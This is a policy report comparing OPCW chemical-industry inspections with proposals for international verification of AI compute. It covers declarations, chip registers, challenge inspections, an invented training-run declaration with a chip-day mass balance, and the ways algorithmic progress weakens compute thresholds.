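The government stays involved throughout the inspection. Inspectors may not operate the plant, so they ask site staff to perform any operation they want to see. If they want a photograph, a representative of the government or the company takes it. When something is unclear, they ask the government's representative, who must explain it. In the United States, the leader of the BIS escort team decides whether a request to see a building, object or record is reasonable.

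Inspectors may interview any of the plant's staff, but only with government representatives present, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the government receives the question in writing. The inspectors can note any refusal in their report. These rules protect companies from questions unrelated to the inspection, but an employee who suspected illegal work would have to raise it in front of officials from their own government.

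### Records and samples

Inspectors check quantities mainly with a calculation called a mass balance. They add a site's stock at the start of the year to what it made and bought. They then compare that total with what the site used, sold, exported, threw away and lost, plus its stock at the end of the year. The two totals should match.

The plant should have no thiodiglycol left, because it sold or exported everything it made. If the invoices accounted for only 7 of the 9 tonnes sold at home, the inspectors would look for the other 2 in the storage tanks and waste records. If they could not find the missing 2 tonnes there, they could not confirm that nobody had diverted them.

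The UK government tells Schedule 2 companies to have three years of production, import and export records ready, as well as records of the raw materials they bought in the past year. The purchase records give inspectors a separate check, because a company that bought enough to make 30 tonnes would have to explain why it made only 12.

For Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, inspectors can see records only if they and the government agree that it would help. In practice, they may still see many records. According to the UK guide, inspectors can be expected to check the previous year's records at both kinds of site. The American regulations require every inspected company to provide the documents it used to prepare its declaration. The treaty therefore leaves the decision about access to the government, which can use national law to require a company to provide its records.

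Unless the treaty requires otherwise, American law also excludes financial, pricing, personnel, research and patent data from inspections, as well as sales data other than shipments.

Sampling gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on the company's paperwork. The treaty states that sampling and analysis "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but makes them optional at Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Although inspectors use sampling mostly at Schedule 2 sites, the UK guide describes it as occasional.

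Site staff normally take the sample while the inspectors and escorts watch, and the inspectors analyse it at the plant if they can. If a result from a Schedule 3 site or OCPF remains unclear, the inspectors need the government's agreement to send the sample to an outside laboratory. Separate rules protect trade secrets that a sample might reveal.

Inspectors have only 24 hours at an OCPF, which leaves little time for detailed work. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for the CWC, describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour". A tour can show what equipment a plant has and what it is doing that day, but it is weaker evidence of what the plant did the rest of the year.

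### Facility agreements and managed access

For a Schedule 2 site, the OPCW and the government normally conclude a facility agreement within 90 days of the first inspection. It specifies how often inspectors can come, how intensive their visits will be and what procedures they will follow. The company is not a party to the agreement, but in the United States it can help BIS prepare for the negotiations, watch them where practicable and comment on the result. It can refuse consent to a later inspection even with an agreement in place.

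Managed access means the host government limits what inspectors can see but provides another way for them to confirm compliance. At an OCPF, the host government has the right to manage access even to the plants that are the focus of the inspection. At a Schedule 2 site, managed access applies to the other parts of the site if no facility agreement covers them.

Suppose an OCPF makes an ingredient for a drug, and a control panel shows the temperatures and timings that give the company an edge over competitors. The company tells the government escorts about the panel before the inspectors arrive, and the escorts have staff cover it with a sheet. The inspectors still need to know that the reactor is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. The company could show them production records with the temperatures blacked out but the product names and amounts visible. It could also let them follow the pipes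 from the reactor to the storage tanks. If doubts remained, a worker could take a sample for the inspectors to test only for scheduled chemicals. If this satisfied them, they would not need to see the panel.

Other methods listed by the UK government include removing unrelated papers, logging off computers and letting fewer inspectors into a sensitive area. It also describes "random selective access", in which inspectors choose one building, filing cabinet or set of documents to examine. Because the company does not know which one they will choose, it would struggle to hide evidence by cleaning up only part of the site. BIS suggests planning a route that avoids sensitive areas, or leaving equipment where it is without drawing attention to it.

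A company hiding a weapons program could use many of the same methods, so under managed access the company must still show that its activities comply. The UK guide warns that companies that use these measures routinely will arouse suspicion and receive more requests for information, and it says they should protect only information that is irrelevant to the treaty. Managed access works for the control panel because the inspectors have other evidence about the same reactor. It would be much less useful if the secret were the only evidence of compliance.

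### From preliminary findings to the final report

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team must present its preliminary findings in writing and review them with the escorts and the company. The company can point out mistakes and sensitive details, and the escorts take up its concerns with the inspectors. The head of the inspection team signs the document, and a government representative countersigns it to show that the government has noted the contents, not that it agrees with them.

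The findings record what the inspectors did, which figures they checked and how well the government cooperated, but they don't include a pass or fail grade. In an OCPF report, for example, two columns show the site's declared and verified details, such as its address, number of plants and range of output.

Under the treaty, the inspectors have 10 days to complete a confidential final report, although the UK government says it usually arrives within two weeks. The report goes to the inspected country's government, which can add written comments before it reaches the Director-General, no later than 30 days after the inspection. American companies send their comments to BIS, which considers them when it prepares its own comments. BIS then writes to the company about anything the company needs to correct. The company must also report the cost of the inspection to BIS within 90 days.

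The OPCW sorts the problems that inspectors find into three groups, including small errors and "issues requiring further attention". Small errors, such as an outdated company name, usually require a correction in the next declaration. Issues requiring further attention are more serious, such as a plant missing from the declaration or a badly wrong production figure. The government and the company must act on these, usually by correcting and resubmitting the declaration.

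An "uncertainty" means the inspectors could not establish something essential. They may have had too few records to complete a mass balance, or too little access to rule out production of a Schedule 1 chemical. The Director-General must then ask the government for an explanation. If the explanation does not resolve the uncertainty, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council, where representatives of other governments sit.

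## The main views on using this channel for AI

OPCW inspectors can check private chemical plants because governments agreed in advance on what to declare, whom to admit and what to do about a doubtful answer. No such agreement covers AI companies, and people who have written about creating one disagree over how much of the chemical system to use. Some would copy most of it. Others would take a few parts, check computer hardware directly, or get information from companies without going through their governments. Sceptics think chemicals and AI are too different for the comparison to help much. Several authors hold more than one of these views.

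### Copying the chemical system

Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, usually housed in large data centres. Supporters of a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention argue that governments could declare these chips and data centres much as they now declare chemical reactors and tonnes of chemicals.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in detail in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of laws and technical controls that would stop anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. They accept that computing power measures danger only indirectly, but they prefer it to testing what a model can do because regulators can quantify it and act before the model exists, while tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

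Al Ramiah and colleagues compare computing power to chemical precursors because anyone training a dangerous model would need it. The table sets their proposals beside the chemical measures they resemble, though not all of the pairings are theirs.

| Chemical Weapons Convention | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| Yearly declarations of plants and chemicals | Mandatory declarations of data centres and a global register of chips |
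| Comparison of trade figures and company records | Records of computing work, and cloud companies' usage logs linked to identified customers |
| Routine inspections | On-site audits of major data centres |
| Challenge inspections | Challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding the limit |
| Suspension of a state's rights, sanctions, or referral to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, withdrawal of computing licences, and chips that authorities can slow down or disable |

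Disabling chips would go well beyond the chemical treaty, since the OPCW cannot switch off a chemical reactor. Al Ramiah and colleagues want this power partly because the OPCW has struggled to enforce its rules against powerful or uncooperative states. They also suggest the chip register could start as a voluntary scheme, before governments agree on a treaty.

One draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), draws partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would require each government to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. It would also ban AI systems trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, initially 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations). Later negotiations would create an agency to enforce the ban.

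*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more specific. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would ban training runs above the same 10^24 FLOP. Governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities and send an international body a register of them. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. A large group is any set of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

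A government would also have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, and give the international body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. This is far more intrusive than the chemical system, under which a company can make a batch of thiodiglycol without the OPCW's permission.

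The draft treats the 1998 US law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for imposing treaty duties on private firms. Under the draft, companies could keep their large data centres, but with international monitoring. According to the commentary on the draft, such precedents show that a measure can be put into practice, but not that it will achieve its aim in AI. The commentary also acknowledges that the political will for the agreement does not exist today.

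Challenge inspections are the part of the chemical treaty that these proposals borrow most often. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, suggests short-notice visits to data centres modelled on the OPCW's. But some drafts change who decides whether an inspection goes ahead:

- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).
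- Under *Article III*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve the inspection. The proposed agency otherwise looks much like the OPCW, with a conference of all members, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat.
- Under *An International Agreement*, the council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Either government could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own data centres.

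Both drafts would make a challenge inspection easier to block than it is under the treaty they copy.

### Borrowing from several treaties

Some researchers think the OPCW is a useful source of ideas but a poor template. Wasil and colleagues compared it with four other arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of sensitive technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They looked at what each was for, what powers it had, who ran it and what happened when it suspected a member of breaking the rules.

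Wasil and colleagues base their main argument for inspections on the Biological Weapons Convention. It bans a whole class of weapons, as the chemical treaty does, but has no formal system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and still ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat, which employed more than 50,000 people. Defectors revealed the program's scale. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong inspection powers and could not depend on self-reporting by governments. The case shows how badly self-reporting can fail, although it does not show that inspectors would have found Biopreparat.

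Wasil and colleagues also draw on how the OPCW attracts and represents its members. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry in member states, and an AI body could likewise offer its members safe applications of AI. The OPCW also reserves some Executive Council seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in their regions, and an AI body could similarly give extra weight to the United States and China.

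They are less impressed by the OPCW's ability to enforce its rules. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures at the UN Security Council. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that international inspectors can supply trusted facts but that enforcement depends on the major powers. He still sees value in an AI agreement, which he thinks would only have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced AI safely. That might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

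*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-country treaties. The paper offers two reasons: hundreds of governments cannot easily arrange to inspect one another, and a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The figures describe what negotiators chose but do not measure how well each choice worked.

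For AI, they propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Unlike the OPCW, it would get its information mainly from monitoring electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and from data that companies volunteered. The monitoring would be similar to that of the nuclear test monitoring body, which has a network of 337 facilities. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong.

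Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a treaty under which an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to make the accusation. They want this because governments have historically not requested such inspections when the suspected country had a powerful protector. They deliberately leave aside whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty.

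*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds several other proposals that combine features of different international bodies. Some authors would also introduce the features gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases for an international AI agency based on the nuclear model. The agency would begin with tests of frontier models and a network of national AI safety institutes. Trial inspections of data centres would come only in the fifth phase, after countries had developed safeguards and begun to monitor compliance with them.

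### Relying on technical checks

The value of a declaration depends on how well it can be checked. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union's AI Act, a now-revoked 2023 American executive order, and Britain's voluntary system all rely on companies to report their own computing figures. None established an independent technical way to confirm those figures. Supporters of technical verification want evidence from the chips and data centres, so that a foreign government has less need to trust the company or the officials who pass on its report.

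Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat a company's report as a claim to test. They divide the work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are accurate and follow the rules, and they must rule out undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The authors identify six sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
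- devices that read the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

In a full system, each source could verify compliance by itself, so a government that deceived one would still have to deceive the others.

If a company declared three training runs but sensors suggested that its data centre had done twice as much computing as those runs required, inspectors would ask what the rest of the computing was for. The calculation would resemble the OPCW's mass balance, though the comparison is this reference's own.

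Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, exempting smaller users. They also want equipment that can confirm a company's claim without exposing its models, data or code. If it worked, rival governments could use it to check each other's companies.

Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on whether staff are willing to talk and how well they can lie.

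Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based measures and found that the ones an international treaty needs most are generally the least developed. Building controls into chips could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of those chips into use could take another four years. Governments may not have much longer than that, because they can impose such controls only while a few firms make nearly all the most advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036.

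Physical inspection is an exception, because Ansari rates it as both usable now and well suited to a treaty with many members. A system that eventually relied on sensors might therefore have to start with inspections like the OPCW's.

### Going around governments

Another way to deal with a government's possible bias is to let companies send information to the public, independent assessors or an international body without going through that government.

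Sofi, who writes about the OPCW itself, comes close to this view. AI developers test whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and he wants them to submit these tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He also wants permanent channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW.

Sofi does not think voluntary publication is enough, because companies choose what to publish. He notes that they release tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but typically give no details about whether those models could assist a chemical attack. Under his proposal, governments would lose control of the reporting but would still need to pass the laws that make disclosure compulsory.

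Another option is to use independent assessors instead of chemical-style declarations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, where some assessors may work inside a company with access like that of its staff. The argument for using them in place of declarations is this reference's own. An assessor who published freely could give foreign governments an account that the company's own government had not edited. Every government would receive it at the same time, whereas the OPCW's rules limit what other states can see. This could also start without a treaty. But a foreign government would have to decide whether to trust the assessor, especially one from the same country as the company.

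Employees can also provide information that their government would rather keep secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the chemical inspectors' right to interview plant staff as a precedent for questioning AI researchers about banned work. The paper also proposes secure channels, some anonymous, for reporting secret AI projects. Miotti's draft treaty would protect whistleblowers who report to a trusted international body instead of their own government.

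### Doubting the comparison

One reason for doubt is that governments have not agreed on a ban for AI like the one on chemical weapons. Wasil points out that the IAEA was founded after the use of atomic bombs had shown the danger, while experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Without an agreed rule, a foreign government could learn from a declaration what a company was doing but would have no shared standard for deciding whether to object. The draft treaties include a ban of their own, but their supporters would then have to persuade governments to accept both the ban and the inspections.

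*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that distrust between major powers could make intrusive inspections politically unacceptable, particularly at data centres or state-run AI programs that a government considers sensitive. It also offers the START treaties as some precedent for such inspections. Rivals did admit each other's inspectors under those treaties, but such access can end when relations worsen. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February.

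Other doubts concern what inspectors could measure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. Research into how models work internally does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

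Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour an OPCW-style body but make a related point. They contrast sarin, which they describe as having no civilian use, with a group of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, which is harder than detecting a substance.

Most of the chemical industry's declarations concern substances and plants that, like AI, are dual-use, so the two fields are more alike than the contrast with sarin suggests. But AI inspectors have no equivalent of the OPCW's test for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

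Even the chips may become harder to count. Ansari reports what he considers the strongest sceptical position in the literature, Mueller's argument that the computing behind AI is "just distributed computing". Governing it would therefore require controlling computing infrastructure in general, which Mueller regards as unrealistic at best. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents. Whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models remains unclear. If it can, a government could declare every large data centre in the country and still miss an important project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that AI research takes relatively few chips, which makes it harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties covered.

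A body modeled on the OPCW could also struggle to keep up with AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, which drives experienced people away. Governments willing to spend more could fix the pay and the time limit, but they would still have to keep rewriting the inspection rules.

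### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. What would an AI company declare in place of tonnes of chemicals?
2. Would company secrets survive the checks?
3. How accurate have the chemical declarations been?
4. Can rivals believe a government that reports on its own companies?
5. What would bring private companies into such a system?

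## What an AI company would declare in place of tonnes of chemicals

Inspectors can check a declaration of 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol because it gives a substance, an amount, a place and a purpose. They can test a sample to see whether it is thiodiglycol, and work out from stocks, purchases and sales whether the plant made 12 tonnes. They can use the address and building number to find the right reactor. If the stated purpose is sale to an ink maker, they can check the ink maker's figures, which should match. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires declarations to include all four kinds of information.

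An AI company's main product is a file, which an inspector cannot weigh. But the company also uses chips and electricity, runs tests and makes plans, and it could report on any of these. The table compares seven candidates for declaration. The comparison with chemical declarations is this report's own.

| Candidate | What an outsider could measure | What rests on the company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
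| Chips held | Number, model, serial numbers and location | Little, if inspectors can enter every site |
| Data-centre power | Electricity use and heat | What the computers were doing |
| Training compute | Chips and running time, from which others can estimate it | How efficiently the chips ran, and which work counts as training |
| Planned training runs | Nothing until the run starts, apart from purchases of chips and power | Whether the plan is firm, and how large the run will be |
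| Evaluation results | The score, if an outsider can repeat the test on the same model | Which tests to run and how hard to try |
| Safety incidents | Only those that become visible outside the company | What counts as an incident |
| Use of AI in AI research | Computing time, if the company opens its logs | How much the AI speeds up the work |

### What outsiders can measure

Chips are the closest equivalent to a chemical, because they have a model name and a location, and an inspector can count them. Governments can also trace them from abroad. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests checking customs records for a surge of chip imports that a region's declared data centres do not explain. A government could evade this check by making chips at home or using older ones, and smuggled chips may leave no records. According to *The Closing Window*, relatively few large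 data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, which makes counting easier, but a government may not let anybody count the chips in its military data centres.

Electricity use is harder to hide but reveals less about what a company is doing. Satellites with infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data centre, and grid data can show how much power it draws. An owner could make detection harder by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, or putting the data centre inside a power plant. According to Ansari's review of hardware measures, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often monitoring electricity use would raise a false alarm.

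Nobody can observe training compute directly, so it has to be calculated. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari also reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a company that disguises its work. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but the counters were designed for debugging and offer little protection against tampering.

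The last three candidates in the table depend much more on the company. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually confirm that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, but someone would still have to show that the test measured the danger. The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how carefully it searches its logs, so a company that reports none could be very safe or could have missed them.

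The use of AI in AI research has no agreed unit. A company could report how much of its code AI writes, how much computing time its AI agents use, or how much AI speeds up its research. It could draw the first two figures from its logs, but for the third it would have to guess how fast the work would have gone without AI. Governments may want this information anyway, because *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without another large training run.

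### An invented declaration for one training run

The company, site and figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for 90 days to train a general-purpose model. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. The chips spend some of that time waiting for data or for each other, so on average they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a figure engineers call utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. The training compute is:

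100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose too that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The site would then draw 140 megawatts and use about 302,000 megawatt-hours during the run. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The invented run would use more than 900 times that.

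If AI declarations followed the chemical model, a company would give exact figures to its government, which would pass them to an international body. Other states would see broad ranges. *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, provides a model, with ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

| Item | International body receives | Other states receive |
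|---|---|---|
| Operator and site | Company, address and building | Company and address |
| Chips | 100,000, with model and serial numbers | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Maximum speed of each chip | 1.00 × 10^15 operations per second, with the number format | Nothing |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May 2029 | First half of 2029 |
| Utilisation | 40.0 per cent | Nothing |
| Training compute | 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
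| Electricity | 302,000 megawatt-hours | Nothing |
| Purpose | General-purpose model, for sale to businesses and the public | General-purpose model |
| Earlier models used | Name of each model whose weights or answers the run draws on | Yes or no |
| Safety tests | Tests planned, then results | Names of the tests |

The ranges would give other states more information than paragraph 11 of the Schedule 2 rules does, since that paragraph omits quantities. A foreign government would want to know the size of a training run, because it would learn almost nothing new from being told only that an AI company had a data centre and was training a model.

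A declared purpose would reveal less about an AI model than it does about a chemical. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), the form for planned production, comes with a list of product-group codes, and a company that enters the code for a pesticide has ruled out many other uses. Declaring a "general-purpose model" would rule out very little, because the same model might write advertisements and look for weaknesses in a power station's software.

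The chemical timetable would also suit AI badly. The government would announce the run in its forecast by about 1 November 2028, four months before it began. If the company decided on the run after that, the government could announce it as late as five days before it began. The exact figures would not be due until 31 March 2030, ten months after the run ended, when the company might already have replaced the model. An AI agreement would need a longer minimum notice period and a report soon after each run.

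### Checking the hardware against the declared runs

Utilisation is the easiest figure in the declaration to adjust. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 15 to 35 per cent when it estimates the cost of the main stage of training, but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. With the same chips and 90 days, utilisation of 15 per cent would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and 5 per cent would give 3.9 × 10^25. If an agreement set a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the company could appear to comply by reporting 12 per cent instead of 40.

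Inspectors could avoid some of this problem by first counting chip-days (one chip in use for one day). The invented site has 100,000 chips, which gives 36.5 million chip-days a year. The company's account should cover all of them, much as a mass balance should cover every tonne of thiodiglycol.

| Use of the chips in 2029 | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Declared 90-day training run | 9.0 |
| Experiments and smaller training runs | 8.0 |
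| Answering customers' requests | 12.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.5 |
| Total the company can account for | 31.5 |
| Available at the site | 36.5 |
| Unexplained | 5.0 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the unexplained 5 million chip-days would be enough for a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half the size of the declared one. Inspectors could use the gap to estimate how large a hidden run could have been, although it would not prove that the company had hidden one.

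The account has to cover more than the final training run. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that final runs make up a minority of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Most of the rest goes on work such as experiments, and a company that only had to declare finished models could hide a sizeable run among them.

The company could also report training as customer service. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when customers use it, so power readings might not distinguish the two. Inspectors could compare the 12 million chip-days with bills and usage logs. If the company rented its chips, they could also compare its account with the cloud company's, as the OPCW can compare a producer's figures with an ink maker's.

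Baker and colleagues describe a stronger check. The company would keep records of its training run, and separate computers that both sides trusted would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched. Sensors in the data centre would show whether the declared work added up to the total. Researchers still have to learn how to predict the power use of a given AI workload and how to detect code or data designed to fool the test. Until then, inspectors could count the chips with some confidence but would have less evidence of what the chips had done.

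### Why training compute is a weakening guide to capability

Even if inspectors confirmed the figure of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP exactly, a foreign government would still want to know how capable the model was. Capability depends on more than the size of the training run.

Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI accounts for this with "effective compute", which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If new methods made training three times as efficient, the invented run would be worth 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP of the older kind. Evidence from chips and electricity meters can support a figure for actual compute, but a figure for effective compute also requires a judgment about how good the company's methods are, and the company has a strong reason to keep those methods secret.

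Estimates of the yearly gain vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates about threefold a year from the fall in the price of using openly available models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware. This figure therefore concerns the cost of running a model, not training it.

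Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. He combined the trends for different levels using weights he calls subjective, and got a gain of about 60-fold a year. The median of the trends was 16-fold a year.

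These rates lead to very different rules. The next table shows how soon a company could match the invented model with a run of only 10^25 FLOP if each rate continued.

| Estimate of yearly gain | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| Halving every eight months (Epoch AI) | 3 years and 4 months |
| Fourfold (Amodei) | 2 years and 6 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 1 year and 3 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 10 months |

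Scher's figure concerns catching up with capabilities that already exist, so it is weaker evidence of how fast the leading models improve. But catching up matters for a treaty, because a rule against dangerous models has to cover every company that builds one, not just the first.

Some algorithmic gains may help only those who already have a lot of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines whether the most important improvements save the same proportion of computing in small runs as in large ones. If they save more in large runs, small groups will catch up more slowly than expected from the averages, and large data centres will remain the right places to watch.

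Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyse the chip and AI industries, argue that major gains in capability now come from using more computing for it. A declaration can include that computing if the rules count every stage of training, but it would not capture the quality of the tasks on which the model practises. Two companies could declare the same number of operations and get very different models because one had bought better tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such practice environments in the following year.

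Distillation also breaks the link. When a company trains a small model on a large one's answers, the small model keeps much of the large one's ability. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, the small model's ability then no longer depends on the size of its own training run. The invented declaration therefore has a line for earlier models. If the company named the large model, inspectors could add that model's training compute to their assessment. They would have trouble doing this if the large model belonged to a foreign competitor and the company had copied its answers without permission.

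The fourth problem is that a trained model can often solve harder tasks if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but might take only 10^24 in one that does more work on each question. A company could therefore stay a hundred times below a training limit and make up the difference by using more computing when the model runs.

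Hardware figures can also understate this growth. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. A register that recorded only the chips' computing capacity would have shown the smaller increase.

### Keeping a compute threshold useful

Few of the people who raise these problems want to stop counting compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari concludes that training thresholds are a useful first screen but cannot be the whole system. Governments can still use large runs to identify which companies to look at more closely, even if a small run no longer shows that a model is harmless.

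*The Closing Window* proposes lowering the threshold as algorithms improve and monitoring smaller groups of chips. For training spread over many small sites, it suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored site may have, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic. It treats long reasoning at run time as a smaller concern, because dangerous amounts might need large data centres that inspectors already watch. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, counting compute would no longer work. The paper therefore also recommends restrictions on some AI research, which would be far more intrusive than a declaration.

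Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold. They suggest testing new models on a broad set of capabilities and adjusting the limit when one reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Evaluations can compare models fairly well, and this method does not require them to detect every danger. It requires honest figures for both the scores and the compute.

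The panel would face pressure both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Ansari's hardware review reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want the European Union to raise its threshold tenfold for that reason. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold gradually covers more ordinary models. But more efficient algorithms also let dangerous models fall below it, and raising the threshold would make that problem worse.

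### How the chemical lists age

The Chemical Weapons Convention has also had to deal with change, though far more slowly. Its schedules stayed the same from 1997 until 2020, and changed only after somebody used an unlisted nerve agent in an English city.

The agent was a Novichok, from one of several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations for fear of exposing intelligence sources and telling other countries about a new kind of weapon. A former Soviet chemist later published the structures in a book. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011 but could find no information to confirm the claims, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022).

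On 4 March 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury. In April, governments began to discuss changing the Convention's schedules. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok.

An ordinary amendment to the treaty fails if a single State Party votes against it, and every state that votes in favour must then ratify it. The schedules have a quicker procedure, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments* sets out:

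1. A State Party sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend adoption or rejection.
3. The States Parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
4. If any state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

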